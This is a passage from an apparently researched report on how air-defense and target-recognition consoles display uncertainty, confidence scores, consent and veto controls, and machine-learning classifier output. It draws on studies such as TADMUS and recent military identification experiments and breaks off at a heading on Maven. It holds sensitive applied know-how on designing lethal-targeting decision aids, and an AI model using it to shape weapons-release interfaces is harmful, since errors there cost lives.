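Participants with degraded icons alone did better on some measures and equally well on the rest, so adding the exact probability brought no measurable benefit in this task. The result supports showing doubt in the symbol itself, where operators can see it without reading text. But each contact was either hostile or friendly, so a single scale from one to the other was enough. For the invented track, a blend of missile and friendly aircraft would leave out "other", and a blurred missile would not show that the main alternative was friendly.

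Bisantz and colleagues later compared blurred and colored icons, phrases, numbers and combinations of these in *Displaying uncertainty* (2005). The format made little difference, but participants did better when the display divided probability into finer steps. A designer could therefore choose a format that saves space, as long as it has enough steps. Three levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high", might put 55% and 65% in the same group. But an operator may not be able to tell many levels of blur apart on a symbol 5 millimeters across, and the researchers did not test the icons on a map as crowded as a warship's.

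The best format also depends on what is uncertain. In *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014), 15 submarine officers judged a vessel's position from passive sonar, which gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. The display showed the uncertainty either as an area on a map or as a table of possible solutions. The map improved accuracy, but the difference was reliable only for the eight officers who did not teach this kind of work. With the map, those eight performed almost as well as the seven experts. Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue that the format should match the problem, so a doubtful position should appear as an area. By that reasoning, a blurred symbol is a questionable way to show doubtful identity, because an operator could take it to mean that the position is uncertain.

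Digits and shapes have different strengths under time pressure. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 people to classify a system into one of four states from four variables. Half saw the variables as two-digit numbers, and half saw them as a four-sided shape. After training, each person had to answer within limits based on their own average response time:

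| Viewing time | Correct with digits | Correct with shapes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98% | 93% |
| Own average | 90% | 81% |
| Half of it | 88% | 80% |
| A quarter of it | 58% | 73% |

These limits gave the digit group about twice as long as the shape group, so comparing results at equal times is also useful. With about 1.8 seconds, people got 88% right with digits and 81% with shapes. With about 0.9 seconds, they got 58% right with digits and 80% with shapes. Digits were therefore better than shapes only when people had time to read them.

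Shapes worked worst for cases near the border between two states, while people who saw digits had no such difficulty until the shortest time limit. This is a problem for air defense because a track at 55 to 40 is also near a border, where the operator most needs an accurate display. Coury and Boulette suggest using both formats. A shape could give a quick impression of a clear case, with the numbers available for a doubtful one.

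*Validation of the DEI Technique for Large-Scale Display Evaluation* (Siegel and Federman, 1967), an Air Force study of large displays showing threats and missile batteries, found that pictures were better than tables for making decisions but no better for looking up facts. Decisions also got worse as the displays contained more facts. Showing a full list of evidence and probabilities for every track could therefore harm the decisions it is meant to support.

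### Do confidence figures improve decisions?

People generally rely on an aid more appropriately when they know how reliable it is, according to the research reviewed in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021). That paper concerns mine detection, where false alarms and misses have different consequences, as they do in air defense. A crew told only that an aid is "80% reliable" does not know whether it more often mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles or missiles for friendly aircraft.

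Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to display the reliability of a combat identification aid, which helps a soldier tell friendly troops from others. They showed reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh (a patch of scattered colored cells), either together with the target's identity or separately from it. In a simulated battle, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together, and distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, where participants saw still scenes only briefly, the mesh was better only at lower levels of reliability.

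An air-defense console should show the machine's confidence beside its classification, such as "55%" next to "MISSILE", because an operator who must look elsewhere for the confidence value may act on the label alone.

A more recent test was less encouraging. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) asked soldiers in virtual reality to use an approaching figure's camouflage to judge whether it was a friend or an enemy. A simulated aid put a box around the figure, either alone or with a threat estimate above it. The estimate appeared as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots, and changed up to ten times a second. The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy, especially the dots, because people often understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". They found little evidence of any improvement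 among the 29 soldiers they analyzed.

The bar and dots did seem to make soldiers less cautious about distant figures in unmistakable camouflage. An estimated 18% of "enemy" judgments about these figures were wrong with the box alone, compared with 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. The ranges are wide (6% to 34% for the box and 20% to 47% for the dots), so the size of the change is uncertain. Gardony and colleagues interpret it as greater trust in the aid when the target was hard to see. If so, a display meant to communicate doubt may have made soldiers more willing to call someone an enemy.

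Confidence figures take time to read, and people misread them. If each track had three figures and each figure took half a second to read, reading them for 40 tracks would take a minute. An operator might also take "missile 55%" to mean that the missile has a 55% chance of hitting the ship, or that the decision aid is right 55% of the time. Gardony and colleagues note that even experts often misunderstand error bars.

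An aid's overall reliability is easily confused with its confidence in one track. An aid could be right about 95% of tracks overall and still correctly show low confidence in one of them. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) discusses earlier reviews that found an average threshold of about 70% reliability, below which aids interfere with performance. Monfort cautions against applying that average directly to battlefield identification, because it came from very different studies. The threshold also concerns overall reliability, so it is not a reason to ignore a track marked 55%.

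Hiding the details until someone asks for them saves reading time. In the satellite-image task in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), participants first saw only whether the system had found troops. They could then review three pieces of satellite data and a statement of the system's confidence. But Howell, Lane and Holden (1988) point out in *Human Cognition and Information Display in C3I System Tasks* that the operator then has to make another decision, about whether to ask. An operator who believes the machine's classification has little reason to ask for the details.

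A compromise would keep clear cases short and expand doubtful ones automatically. A track at 98% could show only "MISSILE", while the invented track would show "MISSILE 55 / FRIEND 40". The rule should depend on the most harmful alternative as well as the top figure, because a 10% chance of a friendly aircraft matters more than a 10% chance of debris. This would answer the objection about time, but training would still have to address the one about misreading.

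### Consent, veto and the buttons

The crew also needs a way to accept or reject a recommendation. Howell and colleagues write that a commander must keep at least the ability to monitor the system, the skills to take over, and "an override or sign-off capability". Sign-off means that the system fires only with a person's consent, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. An override lets a person stop the system from firing when it would otherwise do so on its own, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

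The choice matters most when the operator does nothing. Suppose an aid recommends firing at 100 tracks. The operator is too busy to answer one in five before time runs out, and judges all the others correctly:

| Tracks the aid recommends engaging | If firing needs consent | If stopping needs a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles, 10 friendly aircraft | 18 missiles get through | The system fires at 2 friendly aircraft |
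| 10 missiles, 90 friendly aircraft | 2 missiles get through | The system fires at 18 friendly aircraft |

A veto makes more sense in a heavy raid with few friendly aircraft nearby, and consent when false alarms outnumber missiles. This calculation overstates how well both arrangements work, because it assumes that an operator who answers is always right. An operator who has approved 50 correct recommendations in a row may approve the 51st without reading it, in which case consent protects the aircraft no better than a veto would.

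The layout of the controls can produce the same result. Fitts's law, a standard formula for pointing movements, gives the time to reach a button as

time = a + b × log₂(2 × distance ÷ width).

Making a "HOLD" button half as wide as "FIRE" and putting it twice as far away adds two units to the logarithm in Fitts's law, so with a typical *b* of about 0.15 seconds, reaching it takes only 0.3 seconds longer. Extra steps add far more time. If one press accepts the recommendation but rejecting it means opening a menu, finding the track and giving a reason, a busy operator has a strong incentive to accept. A fairer layout would put "FIRE" and "HOLD" side by side, with one press for each and neither selected in advance.

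Patriot operators had the engage and override buttons directly in front of them, so reaching the controls was not the main obstacle to a veto. They had to know that the system was about to fire and have a reason to object. A veto screen should therefore show a countdown and the strongest evidence against firing, for example "Fires in 8 seconds. Friend 40%. IFF down." If the system needs the operator's consent to fire, the same evidence belongs beside the "FIRE" button.

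Asking the operator to confirm the target's type before firing would make an automatic press less likely, but would add a second or two. The system could ask only when a friendly aircraft is a serious possibility, and even switch from veto to consent for those tracks. But the switch would rely on the aid's percentages, so if the aid wrongly showed a 99% chance of a missile, the veto would stay in place. Operators would also have to know which rule applied to each track. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, similar confusion about modes led to the launch.

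## Redesigned consoles tested against the old ones

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) trace the program to both that incident and the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, whose captain judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless shortly before its missiles hit the ship. The program therefore had to guard against both firing on harmless aircraft and failing to respond to hostile ones. A display that only made crews act sooner would reduce the second mistake but could make the first more likely.

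The researchers began with a study of how Aegis officers made decisions. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) had analyzed 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions, 103 about what was happening and 80 about what to do. Officers made about 87% of their judgments about the situation by "feature matching", or recognizing a pattern they had seen before. For the rest they used "story generation", building an explanation that made sense of conflicting facts. They compared several courses of action in only 5% of cases.

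The TADMUS designers concluded that a display should mainly help officers recognize a situation. That fits how experts work, but recognition can also go wrong, as it did when the Vincennes's TIC thought he recognized an F-14 attack.

### Baseline tests on the existing displays

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes pilot sessions in which ten teams each went through three scenarios in a laboratory with six networked computers that imitated Aegis consoles. Observers counted 148 errors. The most common error, losing the tactical picture, occurred 33 times, including 18 times in a single scenario. In another 21 cases, crews did not act on a message from a teammate. During one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile aircraft, even when ordering action against it.

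The main baseline test used six pairs of officers, each made up of a captain and a tactical action officer. Navy personnel working with the researchers filled the other positions, so that differences between support crews would not affect the results. Each pair handled four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest plus background traffic. Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 tactically significant errors (range nine to 22), though it is unclear whether the average is per scenario or per team. The officers took only half the actions the rules of engagement required. In two cases they fired at a Mirage fighter without first completing the required steps, such as identifying or warning it.

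Some of the memory errors closely resembled those on the Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, confused climbing with descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. They also kept their first assessment of a track when new information contradicted it. The error counts suggest that the Vincennes crew was not unusual in making such mistakes. However, the researchers deliberately made the scenarios crowded and ambiguous, so the counts do not show how often these errors occur on an ordinary watch.

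### The six modules

The designers wanted to present data the ship already had in a form that required less remembering, without filtering it or making the decision for the officers. The second version of their decision support system, DSS-2, filled two touch screens:

| Module | What went in | What appeared | Error it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Track positions, identities and threat ratings | Colored NTDS symbols on a muted map; the operator could replace them with track numbers | Losing a track or confusing its number |
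| Multiple track readouts | Data and alerts for the highest-priority tracks | A row of small readouts, with the highest priority on the left | Concentrating on one track and neglecting others |
| Track profile | Past altitudes and ranges; weapon ranges | A plot of altitude against range, with the areas that the ship's and the target's weapons could reach | Forgetting or confusing earlier altitudes |
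| Response manager | Battle orders, the track's range and actions already taken | A bar for each action, showing when to take it, and a moving line for the track's range | Omitting required warnings or defenses |
| Track summary | Sensor data, IFF replies and intelligence | A labeled text readout with an arrow for climbing, level or descending | Misremembering a track's data |
| Basis for assessment | The data behind the system's threat rating | Evidence for and against the rating, and the assumptions it required | Keeping a first assessment despite new evidence |

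The small readouts changed places as priorities changed, and the designers expected this movement to catch an officer's eye. Each readout had a button that lit up for a new alert. The alert list showed how long ago each event had happened, because officers cared more about that than about the clock time. These features let an officer monitor several aircraft without hooking any of them. However, if the readouts swapped places just as an officer reached for one, the officer could select the wrong track.

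The altitude arrow appeared in both the small readouts and the track summary, and resembled the "ascending" or "descending" marking that Crowe had wanted. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the first version of the system without mentioning an arrow. The main evaluation used that version, so the officers may never have tried the arrow.

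Most of the modules showed status, but the response manager also listed what to do next. This could help crews who missed half their required actions. But with an unidentified airliner, the range line would keep moving toward the final actions even if the crew had learned nothing more about the aircraft, which could make officers feel they had to fire before time ran out.

### Flight 655 on the new display

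The track profile was a history plot, on which Flight 655's steady climb would have been easy to see.

A descent that had only just begun would be harder to rule out. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes an early version, shown to experienced officers, that plotted altitude over the previous 12 minutes on a scale up to 40,000 feet. On that scale, the airliner's climb would have filled more than a quarter of the plot's height, while the drop from 11,000 to 10,000 feet that the TIC recalled would have filled only one-fortieth.

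The track profile's weapon areas could have made the airliner look more dangerous. The profile drew the worst-case area from which a target could launch a weapon, and that area depends on the target's type. If it had relied on the operator's "F-14" tag, it would have drawn a fighter's weapon range for an airliner, beside a flight path that the radar had measured correctly.

The basis-for-assessment panel might have shown the following for the rating "threat":

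| Evidence for | Assumptions | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| It took off from an airfield with military aircraft | It carries a weapon that can hit the ship | It is climbing steadily |
| It is flying almost straight toward the ship | Its Mode III reply is camouflage | Its track has only Mode III replies |
| It has not answered radio warnings | Its pilots hear the warnings and are ignoring them | It is inside an airway |

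If the computer had listed only replies it had matched to the track, the military code 1100 would have been missing from the panel. An officer could then have noticed that nothing in the data supported the F-14 report. But "F-14" would probably have headed the first column if the panel had accepted an operator's identification as evidence.

The panel could also present one fact as two pieces of evidence. *Decision Aids in Airborne Command and Control Platforms* (Hines, 1998) reproduces a sample panel that lists "Origin near airbase" and "Origin in territory" as separate evidence for a threat. Flight 655 would have met both conditions just by taking off from Bandar Abbas.

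Hines, who had served as a commander on the Navy's E-2C radar aircraft, thought the panel was excellent but doubted that a crew on an intense flight would have time to do more than glance at it for confirmation. That would defeat much of its purpose, because someone looking for confirmation can read the first column and skip the third.

### Eight teams with and without the new display

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version with eight experienced pairs of captains and tactical action officers. Each pair completed two scenarios with the existing displays alone and two with the new display added, making 32 runs in all, and the order varied between pairs. The first version had no map of its own, so the officers used the existing one. It included a module that compared each track with typical threats, but the officers disliked it and the designers later dropped it.

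| Measure | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts named late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings, and targets illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Rate of spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly lower; effect size about 0.54 |
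| Share of communication about critical contacts | Slightly higher but not significant; effect size about 0.24 |

The effect sizes are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, calculated from the reported t statistics of 2.16 (a moderate effect) and 0.96 (a small one). Both tests seem to have used 16 pairs of observations from only eight teams. Observations from the same team are likely to be similar, so the significant result is probably less certain than it looks. For critical contacts and defensive actions, the researchers reported percentages in bar charts and a significance level below 0.05, but no effect sizes.

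Crews who recognize a critical contact early have more time to identify it, but the results do not include a count of mistaken shots at harmless aircraft. Earlier defense would have helped the Stark, while the Vincennes crew needed to recognize that no defense was necessary. The main support for the display's value in a case like the Vincennes is the opinion of the officers, who rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

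The result for warnings is also hard to interpret. Several experts argued that a captain who understands the situation may reasonably hold back a provocative warning. This is plausible, so neither an increase nor a decrease in warnings would clearly count against the display.

The crews' questions are better evidence that they used the information on the screen. About a fifth of their messages clarified something. With the new display, fewer of these messages were about speed and altitude, electronic signals or the overall picture, all of which the display showed. Questions about where a track was on the map were just as common as before. The researchers had predicted this, since the display was not linked to the map.

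The officers rated the display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness, and observers who checked once a minute found them looking at it 66% of the time. However, they had it in addition to their old screens, so they had more space and some data they would otherwise have had to request by voice. The test cannot separate the benefit of a better layout from that of extra information.

The evaluation also cannot show which modules helped. Hutchins and colleagues had planned to test them individually and in combination, but Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to assess them separately. The designers ran the evaluation themselves, and they do not say that the experts who scored the teams' actions were unaware of which display each team had used.

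### Twelve untrained officers, and a test with training

A student at the Naval Postgraduate School ran a more independent check, although one of the designers provided the resources. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested DSS-2 with 12 officers, who worked through 23 tasks without training. The target was 90% success, which allowed one failure per task.

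The system missed its targets for task completion and ease of use but met its target for satisfaction. Six of the 12 officers made errors identifying the potential threats, and three could not correctly determine whether a particular track was close enough to launch its weapons. All 12 nevertheless said they enjoyed using the system and thought it would be a significant step forward.

Before the tasks, most officers took the track profile for a display of their own ship's weapons. Three also thought the track summary described their own ship. The test was partly responsible for these mistakes, because Schmorrow did not even tell the officers the modules' names. The experienced officers in the earlier evaluation had valued the track profile because it made a track's behavior easy to see, so its meaning may be obvious only after training. A title such as "Altitude history of TN 4131" would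 make officers less likely to mistake the profile for a weapons display.

The program's last experiment was meant to measure the combined effect of the display and training. It would compare eight six-person teams on ordinary simulated consoles with eight teams that had both the display and about five and a half hours of training. Each team would complete four 30-minute scenarios. Only four teams had finished when Johnston, Paris and Smith described the experiment in June 1999 in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, which gives no results.

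Even a clear result would have left the cause uncertain. The equipped teams attended for two days and the others for one, so any improvement could have come from the display, the training or the extra practice. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but their sessions served mainly to refine the procedure. The instructors also used the display to replay scenarios during training, so the test could not have separated its value as a teaching aid from its value in combat.

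### The AWACS weapons-director console

The US Air Force tested a new interface for weapons directors, who guide fighters toward enemy planes from AWACS radar aircraft. The redesign replaced the old interface instead of adding to it. Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993), in *Designing for Performance*, studied difficult incidents and the directors' decisions, then recommended 11 changes to the display. The project took about ten months and cost about $300,000.

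Seventeen directors used both interfaces in a simulator. They had averaged 1,180 hours on the old one since qualifying, but had only 4.5 hours to learn the new one. A skilled director who did not know which interface they were using rated their performance more than 25% higher with the redesign. The participants also shot down more enemy aircraft, wasted fewer missiles and did better at keeping enemies away from friendly forces. All these improvements were statistically significant.

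With the new interface, the directors responded faster to alerts on the screen. They took slightly longer to respond to spoken messages but were much more accurate. They still reported a higher workload and complained that they needed more practice. Klinger and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity, which is reasonable given the directors' difference in experience with the two interfaces.

This is stronger evidence for a redesign than the TADMUS evaluation provides, because the rater was blind to the interface and the researchers measured the outcome of the fighting. But only one person gave the ratings, and the design team again ran the test. The missions also involved defending against enemy aircraft, so the results provide little evidence about whether a better console would help a crew recognize an airliner.

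### From prototype to ship

In September 1998 Schmorrow wrote that the Navy planned to formally test the TADMUS system aboard a ship in 1999. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, concluded that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users. The published evaluations do not show whether the shipboard test took place, or whether any of the six modules later became part of Aegis.

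Similar features on later consoles would not prove that the fleet adopted TADMUS designs. The Navy's 2007 symbol guide, for example, allows an altitude tag beside a track, but Fogarty had recommended showing altitude on the LSD before TADMUS produced a display, so the tag may not have come from TADMUS. The Multi-Modal Watchstation was experimental, so a TADMUS module on it would not prove that the module had reached the fleet.

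The evaluations also do not show why the Navy might have left a module out, but they reveal several obstacles. One was supplying the modules with data. In the laboratory, a scenario generator fed them directly. In the 1999 experiment, the display and the simulated consoles ran side by side without exchanging data, and role players covered any discrepancies. A ship's version would have to handle missing replies, duplicate tracks and changed track numbers. When the Vincennes changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, for example, the track profile would have had to carry over the aircraft's history, or the first part of its climb would have disappeared from the display.

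Two of the modules also depended on rules that suited the mission. The response manager needed current battle orders, and the row of readouts needed a way to rank threats. Hines thought the ranking would be hard to adapt to an E-2C, whose crew often performs several missions in one flight. On a warship, outdated rules could prompt the wrong action or move an important track out of the row.

A third obstacle was that the researchers had not tested the features separately. The altitude arrow was probably the cheapest feature to add to an existing CRO, since the ship already had the data and the arrow needed almost no space. But the Navy could not tell how much the arrow alone would help.

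## Displays for machine-learning target recognition

The TADMUS panel could list evidence for and against a threat rating because people had written the rules that produced it. A machine-learning classifier has no such rules. Engineers give it many labeled examples, such as radar or camera images of known aircraft, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the correct ones. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could compare the aircraft's descent with Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile and recommend tighter ones. With a trained classifier, nobody can look up the criterion that a track met, and retraining to fix one mistake may change the labels it gives other aircraft.

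The classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, *z*, and commonly converts these into percentages with a formula called softmax:

score for one class = e^z for that class ÷ sum of e^z for all classes

A softmax classifier's percentages add up to 100% even for an object that belongs to none of its classes. Suppose a classifier is trained only on fighters, airliners and missiles, and a new type of drone gets raw scores of 1, 0 and 4 for those classes. The display would show "missile 94%", which means only that "missile" fits the drone much better than the other two labels do.

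A more accurate classifier can also be more likely to mistake unknown objects for known ones. In one comparison in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a stronger image model raised accuracy on known classes from 10.1% to 49.5%, but the rate at which the classifier confidently accepted unknown objects as known also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. In *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), Zhao, Fang and colleagues trace such overconfidence to unknown objects that resemble known classes. A crew could come to trust an updated classifier more because it does better on familiar aircraft, even though it has become more likely to mislabel new ones with high confidence.

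### What an operator would conclude from "90%"

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, if a classifier labels 100 tracks "missile", each with a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are missiles, the scores overstate its accuracy by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

If a display shows "90%" beside each of 100 labels and 30 are wrong, an operator would naturally expect only about ten errors. The difference could change the decision to fire. At a 90% chance that the track is a missile, firing is the better choice unless a mistaken shot would be more than nine times as bad as a missed missile. At 70%, that threshold falls to about 2.3 times.

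Engineers often summarize calibration in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort test cases into bands by score, find the gap between score and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases. If the invented test included 900 other tracks with no gap, the error would be only 0.02. The average can therefore be low even when there is a large gap among the tracks a crew is most likely to fire at.

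Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier's confidence, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. With two classes, dividing by 2.6 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.7. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a classifier for millimeter-wave radio sensing, reports that temperature scaling reduced calibration error by 45 to 70% on four datasets. The classifier had been overconfident on all four. Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it corrects the percentage but not a wrong label.

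The correction also depends on the data engineers used to choose the divisor. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration gets significantly worse when conditions differ from those in the test. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same difficulty with radar images, especially with few training examples. Its test used a standard military collection of only 3,671 images.

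A classifier's calibrated scores can become misleading even if nothing changes except the proportion of missiles. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, so that 90% of tracks scored 0.9 were missiles. If the same classifier were then used where friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles 100 to 1, only about 8% of tracks scored 0.9 would be missiles. Friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles over Iraq in 2003, so this is a realistic danger for air defense.

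Operators are likely to accept a high confidence score without questioning it. In the loan-approval task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people relied more on the AI when it displayed high confidence, and reported less mental effort. The participants knew little about loans, so trained operators may behave differently. The lower effort could mean that people checked the AI's output less, which is harmful if the score is too high.

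### Seven ways to show the result

A display can show more than a label, but each addition has a weakness:

| Display | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Missile 90%" | May overstate accuracy |
| Ranked alternatives | "Missile 55%, friendly aircraft 40%" | Cannot name a class missing from the training data |
| Image crop | A close-up of the object | Needs a camera with a clear view |
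| Highlighted evidence | Colors over the parts that most affected the label | Shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is good |
| Similar past cases | Training examples with known identities | The closest example may still be very different |
| Unfamiliar-object warning | "Unlike training data" | May miss a new object that resembles a known one |
| Withheld label | Nothing until the operator has judged the track | Takes time |

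Two experiments suggest that displaying a confidence figure adds little. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Showing how the aid had reached its advice helped them use it more accurately, but showing its confidence did not. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested a collision-avoidance aid for ships. People followed its advice more appropriately when they were told which variables it used, and adding a confidence measure brought no further gain. Explanations like these are hard to get from a trained classifier. A designer can list the factors the vehicle aid used, such as fuel consumption, but an image classifier may have no comparable list.

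**Ranked alternatives and image crops.** *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, proposes a submarine display that combines several of these options. Its sample classifier has 20 classes of vessel. For a whaling ship, it assigns 28% to "training ship", which the designers treat as fairly civilian, and 20% to the military class "patrol boat". The other 18 classes share the remaining 52%, so an officer would learn more from the total for all military vessels than from the top two classes. No ranking could include the correct class if "whaling ship" was not one of the 20.

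In the proposed display, a red box marks the doubtful vessel, and a warning over the main picture describes the harm that either wrong choice could cause. The officer opens two heatmaps, which highlight the harpoon as evidence for a military vessel and the rigging as evidence for a civilian one. Guided by the heatmap, the officer zooms in on the image, recognizes the harpoon, and concludes that the ship hunts whales. The example is illustrative, and the designers did not test the screens on users.

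An air-defense radar track usually has no such picture. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends letting operators jump from a track to a sensor view with one action and keeping the main evidence in a compact bundle. This is design advice rather than an experimental result. A camera view would let an operator check the classifier's label against another source, but people tend to overrate realistic displays, so a blurred picture could also persuade them too easily.

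Heatmaps and similar explanations, which highlight the evidence behind a classification, have performed poorly in some studies. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated heatmaps the least effective explanation, and one complained that a heatmap shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 people recruited online, in which participants predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

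An explanation that made an operator more confident but no more accurate would make it harder to convince the operator of a mistake. The procedure in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) can detect such explanations. People solved logic puzzles and rated their confidence without help. They could then revise their answers and ratings after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a heatmap or a written explanation. Comparing the last two stages separates the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer.

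**Similar past cases.** The computer can search its training data for the examples closest to the new track, using the classifier's internal representation to measure similarity. If the three nearest examples to a track classified as a missile include two jets in steep descents, the operator has good reason to doubt the classification. Even the nearest example may be a poor match, so the display would need to show how close it is. The recent experiments on target identification did not test this format.

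**Unfamiliar-object warnings.** The HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB design warns the officer when no class scores well. This warning would not have appeared for the invented drone, which scored 94% as a missile. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* proposes a separate check for whether there is enough evidence to accept the highest-scoring class, and flags objects that score high without it. Such a warning needs a threshold, and one that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar tracks would put ten false warnings on a screen with 200 of them.

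Some evidence suggests that people respond well when a classifier indicates its uncertainty. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers, both 80% accurate, one of which could assess when it needed a person's help. In the first round of tests, people trusted the self-assessing classifier about 34% more and were less likely to rely on it wrongly or help it unnecessarily. Only eight people took part in each round.

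**Withheld labels.** In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether faces matched before seeing an automated aid's advice. Their accuracy rose from roughly 65% to 79% after the advice, but they relied on the aid more under time pressure. If operators identify a track before seeing the classifier's label, the crew gets a second opinion that the label has not influenced, though a hurried operator may quickly abandon that opinion. If the first judgment takes ten seconds, a missile flying at 550 knots covers about 1.5 nautical miles. The console could therefore withhold labels while operators identify distant tracks and show them immediately once a track is close.

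### Recent experiments on military identification

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a similar group of civilians to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants compared the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail with a guide, and had either 7 or 10 seconds. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The main results on wrong advice come from the easier trials, where the picture contained enough information to check it:

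| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easy AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy trial | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

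The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians did barely better than guessing during practice, so they had less reason to trust their own answers, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups. They also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Both groups answered before they saw the advice, and an operator who sees the label first might follow it more often.

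The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source as well tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is generally sensible, but here the description was unrelated to the source's accuracy. A console notice such as "extensively tested" could therefore make operators more likely to accept wrong labels as well as right ones.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the totals roughly match the number of all easy trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to include cases where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping a correct answer in those cases is not a rejection of the advice. Kahn and colleagues do not report how long participants took to decide.

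The paper also cites the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. It states that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but Aegis could not make that identification. The crew overlooked correct altitude and IFF data, which is a different mistake from overruling a classifier.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed. They searched sonar images with and without an aid that drew a dashed circle around possible targets. The circle gave no score or reason. When the operators were rested, the results were:

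| Measure | With circles | Without circles |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| False alarm rate | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 89 minutes |

The aid's circles did not improve detection, and there was only weak evidence that they slowed the search. Operators accepted 26.8% of the wrong circles and rejected 21.7% of the correct ones, so they relied on the aid too much in some cases and too little in others. Smith and colleagues withheld the aid's accuracy for security reasons, so readers cannot judge how much it could have helped.

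The operators continued through the night with the circles. Their detection rate stayed near 79%, but after about 24 hours awake, their confidence predicted their accuracy less well and they were more confident in their false alarms. There was no overnight session without circles, so the experiment cannot show whether the aid protected them from the effects of fatigue.

People may also ignore an aid entirely, in which case a better score or heatmap would not help them. *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, an Australian Army study of simulated decisions about lethal force, concluded that people do not necessarily take an AI system's data into account.

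### What Maven users see

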